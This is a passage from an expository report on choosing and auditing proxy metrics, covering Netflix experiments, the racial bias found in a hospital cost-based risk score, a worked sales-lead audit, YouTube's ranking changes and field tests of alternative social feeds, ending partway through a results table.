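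They used the method on 123 past Netflix tests to compare three launch rules:

1. Launch the version with the largest statistically significant gain in the old proxy.
2. Do the same with a new proxy.
3. Launch the version with the largest gain in the new proxy, provided that either proxy shows a significant gain.

When the researchers used the same data for choosing and measuring, rule 3 looked far better than rule 2. When they used separate data for each step, the two rules looked about equal, and both beat rule 1. They estimated that rule 3 would have increased the total gain in Netflix's main metric by more than 33%, and Netflix adopted that rule.

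The 33% is less certain than its adoption might suggest. The p-values were between 0.07 and 0.09, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Chou and colleagues also tried several other rules that they don't report in detail, and picking the best of several reintroduces a little of the winner's curse. They judged the evidence good enough because the possible gain was large and the new rule was easy to introduce. That seems reasonable for a reversible choice between two proxies, but the same evidence would only weakly support a claim that either proxy is good.

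### Why the best proxy depends on the size of the experiment

Firms often look for one proxy to use everywhere. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, show that the best choice changes with the number of users in the test. They define *proxy quality* as the correlation between the measured effect on the proxy and the true effect on the later outcome, and show that it equals:

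quality = alignment / √(1 + noise ratio)

*Alignment* is the correlation, across experiments, between the true effect on the proxy and the true effect on the outcome. The *noise ratio* is the variance that chance adds to the measured proxy effect, divided by the variance of the true proxy effects across experiments. It is inversely proportional to the number of users.

Suppose a firm can choose between clicks, which are precise but only loosely related to renewals, and return visits, which are closely related but noisy:

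| Proxy | Users in test | Alignment | Noise ratio | Quality | Chance of the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 1 million | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 65% |
| Return visits | 1 million | 0.9 | 8 | 0.30 | 60% |
| Clicks | 20 million | 0.5 | 0.0125 | 0.50 | 67% |
| Return visits | 20 million | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 78% |

Clicks are the better proxy in the small test, and return visits are better in the large one. Adding users barely improves clicks as a proxy because the main problem with clicks is poor alignment with the true outcome, which more data can't fix. The last column shows the chance that the proxy moves in the same direction as the true outcome, calculated with Tripuraneni and colleagues' formula, which assumes that effects follow bell curves centred on zero.

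The same reasoning applies to a weighted mix of proxies. Tripuraneni and colleagues choose the weights as an investor chooses shares, seeking a high return relative to risk. Two proxies that carry much the same information shouldn't both get large weights. On 307 experiments from an industrial recommendation system, a mix that adapted to the size of each test had a quality of 0.302, compared with 0.279 for a fixed mix from an earlier method and 0.258 for the best single proxy.

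These scores are low. Under the formula, a proxy with a quality of 0.302 has the right sign about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is compatible with the workshop participants' view that early and late effects usually share a sign, because most of the wrong signs would come from changes with almost no effect, where a mistake matters little. But the low scores suggest that a firm should place limited weight on a small proxy gain in a single test.

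Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that new and old experiments come from the same pool. They acknowledge that their method may not work well where conditions change quickly.

### Blending a proxy with the final metric

Sometimes a firm can already see the outcome it cares about during the test, but can't measure the effect precisely. A video service knows who cancelled during a month-long experiment, for example, but the difference between the groups may be too small to distinguish from chance. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes deciding on a weighted average:

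blend = a × effect on proxy + (1 − a) × effect on final metric

The weight *a* is between 0 and 1. It should be larger when the proxy has tracked the final metric well in past experiments and smaller when the test has many users, because a large test can measure the final metric directly.

Chou applied this to 15 Netflix tests with 50 versions of the product. The final metric was plays and the proxy was clicks. About 60% of versions had a statistically significant effect on clicks, but only 25% had one on plays. The best blend of the two metrics put 100% of the weight on clicks for tests with fewer than about 2 million users per version, 52% at 5 million and about 10% at 25 million. Deciding by clicks alone would have done better than deciding by plays alone at every size in the data, but the blend did better than either.

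Simulations in the same paper show a risk of continuing to use only the proxy. If a change raises clicks without affecting plays, a larger experiment is more likely to detect the extra clicks, so the firm is more likely to launch the useless change. With the blend, this risk gradually falls as the experiment grows, because the blend shifts weight from clicks to plays.

Chou also split the Netflix experiments to check for shared noise and found little, since the split and ordinary regressions gave nearly the same results. The check took little effort and could have ruled the proxy out. The blend still can't correct a fault in the final metric, and plays are not the same as satisfaction or lasting subscriptions.

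### The PROXIMA reliability score

A firm with several candidate proxies might prefer a single grade for each. Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, combines three measurements from past experiments:

score = 0.6 × C + 0.2 × D + 0.2 × (1 − F)

C is the correlation between effects on the proxy and on the later outcome, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. D is the share of experiments in which the two effects have the same sign. F, the *fragility rate*, is the share of user segments in which the proxy moves in the opposite direction from the overall later outcome.

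The fragility rate is the most useful addition, because it could expose a surrogate paradox. In the earlier example, value falls overall while clicks rise among casual browsers, so PROXIMA would flag the browsers. It would not flag the regular buyers, who caused the loss, because their clicks fall along with overall value. An analyst would need to look at both groups to understand the loss.

Amudala tested the score on an advertising dataset from the firm Criteo and a video dataset called KuaiRec. Early visits, the best proxy, scored 0.80 on Criteo and 0.62 on KuaiRec, and led to the same launch decision as the later outcome in 79 of 80 simulated experiments. Ranking the proxies by plain correlation gave the same top proxy on both datasets and led to equally good decisions.

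The test was too easy to show that either method works. The 50 Criteo "experiments" are random slices of a single advertising trial, and the later outcome favoured launching in all 50. In the KuaiRec data, it favoured launching in 29 of 30. Launching every time, without looking at the data, would have been right 100% of the time on Criteo and 96.7% on KuaiRec, the same as the best proxy.

The slices also make the correlation, which is 60% of the score, unreliable. Every Criteo slice tests the same adverts on the same population, so the true effects are essentially the same in each. The slices therefore differ almost entirely by chance, and their correlation measures the shared noise that a placebo test is meant to expose. Amudala acknowledges that random slices don't capture the variety of real experiments and that the effects in some segments may change sign by chance. A convincing test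 would need many different changes, including some that raised the proxy but harmed the outcome.

### Simple surrogates and their limits

Participants in the 2026 workshop broadly agreed that elaborate indices often fail to outperform an *autosurrogate*, the short-run value of the long-run metric. A service that cares about daily users after six months can use daily users after one week, perhaps multiplied by a factor learned from earlier tests. In Zhang and colleagues' study of Netflix, two-week and two-month conclusions usually agreed, so a more complicated proxy could improve little on this.

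The participants mostly judged surrogates by whether they led to the same decision as the later outcome would, which is an easier standard than predicting the size of an effect. They also valued being able to explain a result. A data scientist who can't explain why an index of 40 measurements fell will find it hard to persuade a product team to cancel a launch.

Autosurrogates work poorly in some cases. Monthly users have no obvious short-run equivalent in a one-week test, and a travel site gets too few bookings in a week to learn much from them. A completely new product has no history from which to estimate a conversion factor.

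For firms that do build an index, the participants preferred learning it from experiments rather than ordinary usage records, because experiments are less vulnerable to hidden causes such as users' free time. Few firms have run enough long experiments for this. An index with ten measurements needs at least ten long experiments before a basic regression can estimate its weights, and many more for precise estimates. Other firms have to use records or an autosurrogate. Two organisations at the workshop reported that, in their own tests, effects on indices built from records correlated highly with the later effects, even if the predicted sizes were biased.

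A surrogate works best for the kind of change it was learned from, so a firm has to decide which old experiments are relevant. One way is to group experiments by what each change acted on. For example, two changes that both help people find films faster probably belong in the same analysis, even if different teams made them.

### Long experiments and holdouts

Short tests alone can't show that a proxy predicts what happens a year later. Participants agreed that a firm needs at least some long-run experiments to validate a proxy, and that even a few are very informative. At least seven platforms run some tests of a single feature for three months or more.

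A firm can also keep a holdout on the old system while everyone else receives the new features. The holdout needs to be large because effects on renewal are usually small. If 90% of subscribers renew, comparing a holdout of 100,000 people with a much larger group on the new system gives a standard error of about 0.095 percentage points, which is small enough to reliably detect a difference of around 0.27 points. A holdout of 10,000 could not reliably detect a difference much smaller than 0.85 points.

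Holdouts require engineers to maintain the old system, and some customers go without improvements. They also measure many changes together, so a poor result doesn't show which change caused it. A long test of a single feature avoids that problem, but engineers often keep refining the feature during the test, so the result reflects a series of versions.

Since teams quickly stop changes that look harmful, a firm collects long-run data mainly on changes that looked good or made little difference. Its surrogate may therefore be tested much less on losses than on gains. If a new change cuts clicks by 10%, and no long test included a fall of more than 1%, the forecast of the later outcome is an extrapolation. The firm could correct this by choosing some tests at random to run longer, except where the early harm is serious.

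Short tests also overrepresent frequent users, because someone who visits once a month may not appear in a one-week test. A long holdout drawn from all registered users includes infrequent visitors, who may respond differently.

### When to test a proxy again

A surrogate can stop tracking the later outcome even if its formula and the firm's goal stay the same. A firm should therefore repeat the check when it starts making a new type of change, when it gains a different group of customers, or when teams find a new way to raise the proxy, such as weekly reminders timed to a seven-day metric.

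Other changes are harder to notice, so it also helps to compare forecasts with results regularly. At each launch, the firm can record the predicted effect on renewals, then compare the total with the gain measured against its holdout. Suppose a year's launches were predicted to raise renewals by 2 percentage points, but the measured gain is 0.6, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 0.8. Some of the shortfall may be the winner's curse, because the firm launched the changes that looked best. If the forecast is still 1.5 points after correcting for this, the proxy is probably overstating the launches' effect on renewals, and the firm should repeat the analysis on its most recent experiments before using the proxy for another year.

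## How can a proxy be checked when the valued outcome is not in the data?

A hospital that wants to help the patients with the greatest need can check its proxy by taking a second, more direct measurement of need and using it to compare patients whom the proxy rates the same. No database records need itself, so the hospital cannot wait for the outcome to appear, as a subscription service that ranks by clicks can wait to see who renews.

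### Illness at equal scores

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so software helps to choose the patients. Such tools score about 200 million people a year, according to industry estimates. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used tools, with data from 2013 to 2015 on 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital.

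The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims to predict their total medical costs for the next year. It didn't use race. The hospital automatically referred patients above the 97th percentile to the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

An ordinary accuracy test would have shown little wrong. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

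The researchers then compared illness instead of cost. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. A count of conditions doesn't measure their severity, so they also compared test results. Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

Both comparisons can be right because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. For a given number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues list other possible reasons for the gap, such as poor transport, inflexible jobs, low trust in doctors and discrimination. A model that accurately predicted this lower spending would underestimate Black patients' need.

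To see how much this affected selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This result measures the size of the gap more than what a better score could achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a score has to predict.

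### Three labels for the same patients

A more realistic test was to retrain the model. The researchers built three versions with the same inputs and method, changing only the label. They trained each version on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table shows how much of each outcome the top 3% of patients accounted for:

| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
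|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Avoidable costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, and none did very badly on the others. But the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first row to the last, so the choice of label affected who got help much more than it affected the usual measures of accuracy.

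None of these labels is obviously right. Predicted cost is defensible if the programme exists to save money, but these programmes mostly work by preventing emergencies, which is a reason to prefer avoidable costs. Using any of the three labels also assumes that the patients with the greatest needs gain the most from extra care, and a similar assumption failed for the students who got reminders about financial aid.

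Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If the hospital had drawn patients at random from each band of scores, keeping its enrolment rate for each band, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions from each band would have made it 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers then began working with the company, unpaid, to develop a better score. The 84% reduction was calculated on stored data and doesn't measure what happened to patients afterwards.

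### Later work on health scores

Other health scores have the same weakness. Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022), in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, reviewed four common models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Returning to hospital is an imperfect measure of need because it also depends on insurance and local hospitals. None of the external validation studies they found compared how well the models worked for Black and White patients. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* adds that there is no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking models in use for bias.

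*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to test a label before training a full model on it. The method estimates how much data a small neural network needs to learn to compress and reconstruct each group's records. If a label puts Black and White patients in the same high-risk category but the network needs much more data for one group, the label may be selecting different kinds of patients from the two groups.

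A test of this method on 1,024 patients from the health-cost data found that the two groups' data requirements differed by a factor of about 1.4 when the label was total cost, but did not differ significantly when it was chronic conditions. This is encouraging for such a small sample, but it was already known which label was biased. A label could also select similar patients from both groups and still miss those who most need help.

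### An audit of sales leads

In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) turn the health-cost study into a procedure for other organisations. They distinguish an algorithm's *ideal target*, which is the valued outcome, from its *actual target*, which is the label. In their experience, bias comes far more often from having the wrong target than from predicting the right one badly for one group. Automated checks can catch bad predictions, but a person has to say what the target should have been.

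The same procedure works for sales leads. Suppose a software firm receives 10,000 leads a quarter, has time to call 1,000, and ranks them by expected revenue. The managers mainly want customers who suit the product, because those customers stay and recommend it. Some salespeople suspect the score undervalues schools and other public bodies, whose purchasing rules limit what they can spend in the first year.

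The firm has now named a valued outcome, but it has no record of which leads the product would suit. So it asks its engineers to spend half an hour with a lead's technical staff and judge whether the product would solve their problem. The engineers don't see the lead's score. They can assess leads that the sales team never called, which a survey of customers would miss.

The number of assessments depends on the smallest gap worth finding. If the product suits a share *p* of one group and *q* of the other, the number needed in each group is about:

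n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The factor of 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. The firm needs 136 leads in each group to distinguish a rate of 80% from one of 65%. It would need about 1,090 in each group to distinguish 80% from 75%, so it settles for detecting the larger gap.

The team draws 136 public bodies and 136 private companies at random from the 1,000 leads it would call, and the same numbers from the 1,000 just below the cut-off. The 544 assessments take 272 hours:

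| Position in ranking | Suitable public bodies | Suitable private companies |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 110 of 136 (81%) | 88 of 136 (65%) |
| Next 1,000 | 106 of 136 (78%) | 80 of 136 (59%) |

In the top 1,000, the gap is 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6 to 27), so the salespeople were right. The more useful comparison is between public bodies that just missed a call and private companies that got one (diagonally opposite in the table). The public bodies were suitable more often, and the firm would reach about 13 more suitable leads for every 100 of these companies it replaced with these public bodies. Replacements close to the cut-off would lose little expected revenue, because the scores there are nearly equal.

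This comparison covers whole bands of scores, so the firm should narrow the bands if the two groups' scores are spread differently within them. It should also choose the groups before looking at the results, because a firm that compares twenty unrelated pairs can expect about one significant gap by chance.

The 20 highest-scoring leads need a separate check. A misplaced decimal point would put a lead among them, and the random sample would include only about five. Someone at the firm can read all 20 records.

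The firm next retrains its model with the same inputs and method but a new label: whether an existing customer still used the product every week six months after buying it. It uses this label because it has too few assessments to train on. Suppose the new ranking replaces 180 of the 1,000 leads.

Comparing the two rankings takes the fewest new assessments when only the leads that entered or left the list are assessed. If 80% of the leads that entered are suitable and 60% of those that left are, 79 new assessments from each group are enough to detect the difference. Over the whole list, the same improvement is only 3.6 percentage points, because 820 leads appear in both rankings. Detecting that by sampling the two lists separately would take about 2,450 assessments from each, which is more than either list contains.

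The comparison at equal scores suits this firm because it can make only a fixed number of calls, so each wasted call takes a place from another lead. In emergency departments, by contrast, a missed emergency matters much more than a false alarm, because a quick first assessment takes little time. Nearly all US departments sort patients with an index that combines a nurse's judgement of urgency with a prediction of how many resources the patient will use. When Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues audited the index at one hospital, doctors and nurses first listed the conditions they would least want to miss. The index caught those conditions much more reliably in White patients than in Black patients.

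### Random samples and volunteers

Many firms already collect opinions through reviews and complaint forms, but these can mislead an audit because the buyers who write in may not be typical. Suppose 10,000 people buy a pair of shoes and 20% regret it. If 10% of the buyers with regrets write to the shop and 1% of the others do, the shop receives 280 messages, 71% of them from people with regrets. If the shop instead asked 280 buyers chosen at random and they all answered, the share with regrets would probably be within 5 percentage points of the true 20%.

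This inflation can also distort a shop's ranking of its products if it is larger for some products than for others. Suppose 30% of buyers regret a certain scarf, but only 2% of those write because the scarf was cheap. As before, 1% of the satisfied buyers write. Only 46% of the messages about the scarf then express regret, so it appears to be a better product than the shoes.

Random selection solves this only if people reply. If 30% of a random sample answer and 20% of those regret their purchase, the true figure for the sample could be anywhere from 6% to 76%, depending on how many of the non-responders regret theirs. The shop can narrow the range by phoning a random sample of the non-responders. If 35% of them regret their purchase, the overall estimate is about 31%. Volunteered complaints are still useful for finding faults that nobody thought to ask about, such as a battery that overheats.

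The people affected sometimes know things that experts' measurements leave out. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which researchers trained a model to predict patients' own reports of knee pain from X-rays. The model's severity measure accounted for substantially more of the racial gap in pain than radiologists' standard grades did. The X-rays evidently contained information about pain that the grading system did not capture.

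### Leads that nobody called

Weekly use was a convenient label for the lead score, but the firm has it only for leads that bought the product, and most of those had high scores under the old ranking. The firm doesn't know how low-scoring leads would have used the product. If its software records them as "not using the product", the new model will learn that leads like them are unsuitable, even though the firm never called them.

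The same mistake is common with medical records. A model trained to find people with high blood sugar may count everyone without a test result as healthy, including people who can't easily see a doctor. One organisation that worked with Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues trained its model only on patients who had taken the test, then used it to predict results for everyone else. It planned to send home testing kits to the untested patients with the highest predicted risk. Early results suggested that these patients were disproportionately people of colour and people in poorer areas.

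The kits matter when a model is trained only on tested patients, because those patients may differ from apparently similar people who weren't tested, perhaps because they already had symptoms. Results from the kits can show whether the high predictions were right, but they can't reveal illness among people the model wrongly rated as low risk unless the organisation also sends kits to a random sample of people rated low risk.

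A sales team can estimate how many buyers its ranking misses by phoning a random sample of the leads below the cut-off. Suppose it calls one in ten of the 1,000 leads just below the cut-off and one in a hundred of the 8,000 below those, or 180 leads. If 9 of the first 100 buy and 2 of the other 80 do, scaling up to include the leads it didn't call gives 9 × 10 = 90 buyers in the upper band and 2 × 100 = 200 in the lower one. The lower band's estimate is very rough, since two sales in 80 calls are compatible with anything from about 25 to 700 buyers. The team would need to repeat the exercise for several quarters before relying on it.

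### Construct validity

An audit of a proxy is only as reliable as the second measurement it uses. The engineers might have been wrong about which leads the product suits, and a count of chronic conditions misses illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed. Social scientists have long used the term *construct validity* for the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to capture.

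Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, bring the social scientists' tests to algorithms. They also ask whether a measurement is reliable, which roughly means that repeating it gives a similar answer. Here is how cost might do as a measure of medical need:

| Test | Question | Cost as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does it look plausible? | Yes, sick people usually cost more |
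| Content validity | Does it cover the whole concept and nothing else? | No, it misses untreated illness and includes prices |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of the concept? | Overall yes, but not equally for Black and White patients |
| Discriminant validity | Does it avoid tracking other things? | No, it also tracks access to care |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict what the concept should predict? | Partly, though a health label finds more illness |
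| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Sicker Black patients miss out on places |

Cost passes the easiest tests and the broadest version of the convergent test, because costs and illness are highly correlated across all patients. It fails when patient groups are compared, so an audit that reports a single correlation for everybody can miss the problem.

Adebamowo and colleagues argue that the cost score would have passed even a conventional validity test. Cost reliably measures how much care people use, so an evaluator checking whether the score measured "use of care" would have found nothing wrong. In their view, someone must also ask whether that concept is the ethically appropriate one.

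They did not test this argument on real evaluators, and it is only partly right. If the evaluator had named need as the concept to be measured, cost would have failed the convergent test across groups, which is essentially the comparison that exposed the problem in 2019. But no statistical test can establish that a hospital should care about need instead of use. CarCorp's staff made such choices at every step, and a validity test of the last one would have checked only whether the model identified people with credit scores above 500.

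### Inferring value on Twitter

Social networks have many weak signals of what people value but no direct one. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) treats value as a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity that affects things we can observe. A user who values a post is more likely to like it or reply to it, so a model can use the user's actions to estimate the probability that they valued the post.

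Suppose users value half of the posts they see. They click on 30% of the posts they value and 20% of the others. They like 10% of the posts they value and 1% of the others. Knowing only that a user clicked on a post raises the probability that they value it from 50% to 60%. If clicks and likes are otherwise unrelated, the probability is 94% when the user also liked the post and 58% when they didn't.

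Nobody can measure the click rates on valued and unvalued posts directly, because the data don't record which posts users value. Milli, Belli and Hardt instead use an *anchor*, an action whose meaning is fairly clear. On Twitter they used the "See less often" button. If people press it only on posts they don't value, and if pressing it is unrelated to clicking among those posts, then the click rate on posts where they press it equals the click rate on all unvalued posts. Suppose that rate is 20%, users click on 25% of all posts, and they value half the posts they see. They must then click on 30% of the posts they value.

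The anchor largely determines what "value" means in the model, so choosing it is partly a decision about what the platform should value. The anchor is also volunteered feedback. Few people press such a button, and those who do may be unusually annoyed or unusually keen to tidy their feeds. Milli, Belli and Hardt applied the model to data from millions of Twitter users, but assessed its validity qualitatively. Their work offers a method for combining signals, but little evidence yet that users would prefer the resulting feed. Asking a random sample of users about particular posts would test the model more directly.

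### When extra inputs make a score worse

A firm that has only a biased label may try to compensate by giving the model more information. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that more inputs can make predictions of the valued outcome worse, even though they generally improve predictions of the label.

One example is a score that predicts arrests when the court wants to know about crimes. Suppose people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an average of six offences a year. Police make an arrest for half of the offences in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second. One person from each neighbourhood was arrested twice last year. The person from the first probably committed about four offences, and the person from the second about eight.

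Unusual years tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, so suppose each person's expected number of offences next year is halfway between last year's figure and the average of six:

| Neighbourhood | Arrests last year | Likely offences last year | Expected offences next year | Expected arrests next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Lightly policed | 2 | 8 | 7 | 1.75 |

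A model that uses neighbourhood as an input will give the first person the higher score. That score is accurate as a prediction of arrests but not of offences. A model that uses only the number of past arrests will give both people the same score, which predicts arrests less accurately but offences more accurately.

A model should leave out an input if, among cases that are alike in all the other inputs, it rises with the label but falls with the valued outcome, or the reverse. The same applies if, among those cases, the input is related to the label but not to the valued outcome. The proof of this general rule measures accuracy by squared error and assumes that the prediction is linear in the input. If the label's errors are purely random, the rule doesn't apply and more information generally helps.

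The three researchers also tried this on a version of the health-cost data that Obermeyer's team had released, with synthetic values to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost. One used 150 inputs, and the other used 128 because it left out past costs and demographic details such as age, sex and race. At every programme size, the model with 128 inputs selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. It also selected more Black patients.

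Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues advise organisations to worry more about the target than about the inputs. The original cost score supports this advice, since it was biased even though it didn't use race. Changing the label is usually the better fix, but a firm that buys its score from a supplier may be unable to change the label and still have some control over the inputs.

To apply the rule, the firm has to know how each input relates to the valued outcome, which it doesn't record. A small sample in which that outcome is measured directly can help, even if it is far too small to train a model. The software firm could use its 544 assessments to test whether a lead score ranks suitable leads higher with or without the customer's past spending. It would have to give more weight to the private companies, because it assessed a smaller share of them.

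## What can be changed when a proxy and the goal diverge?

A firm whose score no longer tracks its goal can sort by a different number, limit how far the software optimizes the score, or hand some decisions back to people. It rarely has to scrap the software. Changing the number is usually the smallest step, because the rest of the system stays as it is.

### YouTube's changes of objective

In 2008 YouTube ranked videos by popularity and showed everybody the same "Trending" page. It later personalised its recommendations but still designed them to attract views. *On YouTube's recommendation system* gives the example of a tennis fan who wants highlights of a Wimbledon match but, because of misleading titles, clicks on one video after another of people talking about it in their bedrooms.

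In 2012 YouTube added watch time to its ranking criteria, and views immediately fell by 20%. It told creators that it now favoured videos that led to longer sessions on the site, including time spent on whatever the viewer watched next. Some creators had already shortened their videos so that more viewers would reach the end, while others had lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube warned that neither tactic would necessarily work.

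Watch time also counts the hours people spend on videos late at night and later regret. A YouTube spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent watching as "valued" only if they give the video four or five. Most people don't answer, so a model predicts the rating they would have given. Engineers check the predictions against some real answers that they keep out of the training data.

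Suppose viewers watch one video for 20 minutes on average and 40% of them rate it highly, while they watch another for 12 minutes on average and 90% rate it highly. The first video ranks higher by watch time, but if ratings don't depend on how long people watched, the second ranks higher by valued watch time, which counts only the minutes watched by people who rated the video highly. The second averages 10.8 of these minutes per viewer, compared with 8 for the first.

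Ratings miss things too, since a viewer can give five stars to a video claiming the Earth is flat. YouTube therefore pays people to judge whether videos are misleading or harmful, and trains classifiers on their judgements. It began demoting "borderline" videos in 2019, and says that Americans then spent 70% less time watching such videos that it recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. This shows that the demotion reduced viewing, but not how much harm it prevented.

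YouTube now says one of its two goals is to maximise "long-term viewer satisfaction". The Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on internet policy, argues that the company still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being. Outsiders can't easily settle this because YouTube says its system has no set formula that anyone could look up to see how much a good rating counts relative to watch time.

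Each change addressed a fault found through years of use. A new proxy also starts with less evidence behind it, because the firm's past experiments may have tested only the previous one.

### Adding terms to the score

A firm can also keep its proxy and add measures of what the proxy leaves out. Most platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe give substantial weight to *quality metrics*, which score an item regardless of who is looking at it. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice. Facebook has considered how much traffic a website gets from other sources, since a site that people visit only from Facebook may be relying on clickbait. In October 2026 YouTube said it would focus on originality when recommending Shorts, its short videos (Romero, 2026, *YouTube says Shorts recommendations won't surface unoriginal content*).

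*Item-level surveys* ask a user about one post, such as whether it was worth their time. Platforms usually choose respondents at random, which avoids the bias of volunteered complaints. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys. One said its models' predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' answers.

That prediction is weak, accounting for only 4% of the variation in answers, but it can still be useful when a system has many posts to choose from. If predictions and answers follow bell curves, the 10% of posts with the highest predicted answers would receive actual answers averaging 0.35 standard deviations above the mean. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated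 with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

Survey results depend on the wording. People answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" On five-point scales they seldom choose anything below four, and YouTube once responded by offering options that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". A platform can also try questions until it finds an innocuous one that justifies a demotion it already wanted. In March 2026 YouTube began asking some viewers whether a video felt like "AI slop" (The Daily Dot, *YouTube's new prompt asking “does this feel like AI slop?” raises questions*, 2026), but someone could answer "extremely" and still have enjoyed the video.

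A third kind of term rewards engagement from people who usually disagree, an approach called *bridging*. Suppose 200 Democrats and no Republicans like one comment, while 60 of each like another. Ranking by total likes puts the first comment on top, but ranking by the smaller of the two parties' counts puts the second there. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments with politically diverse engagement tended to be of much higher quality. Bridging undervalues posts that matter a great deal to one group and not at all to the other.

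### Learning the weights

Somebody then has to decide how much each term counts. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DCEO*, describe how a search engine at the Chinese retailer Alibaba learned part of its ranking formula from shoppers' later spending. The engine's existing score adds up the logarithms of several predictions, each with a fixed weight. The new method adds one more term:

ranking score = existing score + λ × log(p)

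p = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₇v₁₇

The v's are 17 predictions about a product, such as the chance of a click or the chance that a click leads to a purchase above a certain price. The w's are weights that add up to 1 and vary with the shopper and the search. λ is a fixed number that controls how much p affects the order.

Suppose there are only two predictions, one for clicks and one for expensive purchases, put on a common scale. Product A scores 0.12 and 0.05, and product B scores 0.08 and 0.15. For a shopper with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted sum p is 0.106 for A and 0.094 for B, so A ranks first. For a shopper with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, p is 0.099 for A and 0.101 for B, so B ranks first.

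To learn the weights, the researchers train two neural networks together. The *actor* chooses the weights. The *critic* predicts how much a shopper will spend over four days from what the firm knows about the shopper and the average p of the products they saw. The critic makes this prediction twice, once with the actual average and once with an average 5% higher. The researchers measure alignment with the goal as:

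relative causal effect = (predicted spending with p 5% higher − predicted spending now) / predicted spending now

The actor learns weights that make this effect large. A second training term rewards the actor for giving a higher average p to shoppers who spend more than expected from their profiles.

With both terms, the estimated effect was 5.3%, compared with 2.2% when the actor was optimised only for predicted spending. But the second term alone gave 4.8% and the causal term alone gave 3.1%, so it isn't clear that optimising the causal effect produced most of the gain. The critic also learns from ordinary logs, where a shopper's intention to buy can raise both p and spending. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest varying λ at random to get better data.

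A 41-day live test is stronger evidence. It compared the learned term with a similar extra term based on expected revenue. The learned term raised total sales and clicks by 0.36% each and purchases by 0.12%. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so the gain in sales could be due to chance. A rise of almost the same size in the Walmart test by Desai and colleagues was not statistically significant, though the two tests may have had different numbers of shoppers.

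The method finds weights for whatever goal the engineers give it. The actor put 99.9% of the weight on the chance of a click when they chose four-day clicks as the goal, and 40% when they chose four-day spending. Four-day spending still doesn't measure whether people were happy with what they bought.

### Field tests of alternative feeds

Researchers can now test different ranking formulas without a platform's permission, with browser extensions that rearrange a feed before the user sees it. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest such test, randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. The extensions changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election.

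Two of the alternatives moved posts up if a classifier found qualities such as compassion or reasoning in them, and one of these also moved insults and moral outrage down. The third replaced some political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of the two parties. The fourth chose political posts that a language model expected both sides to value, and the fifth added news from 95 credible sources. The results for all five together were:

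| Measure | Change compared with normal feeds |
|---|---|
| Index of hostility between parties | −0.027 standard deviations |
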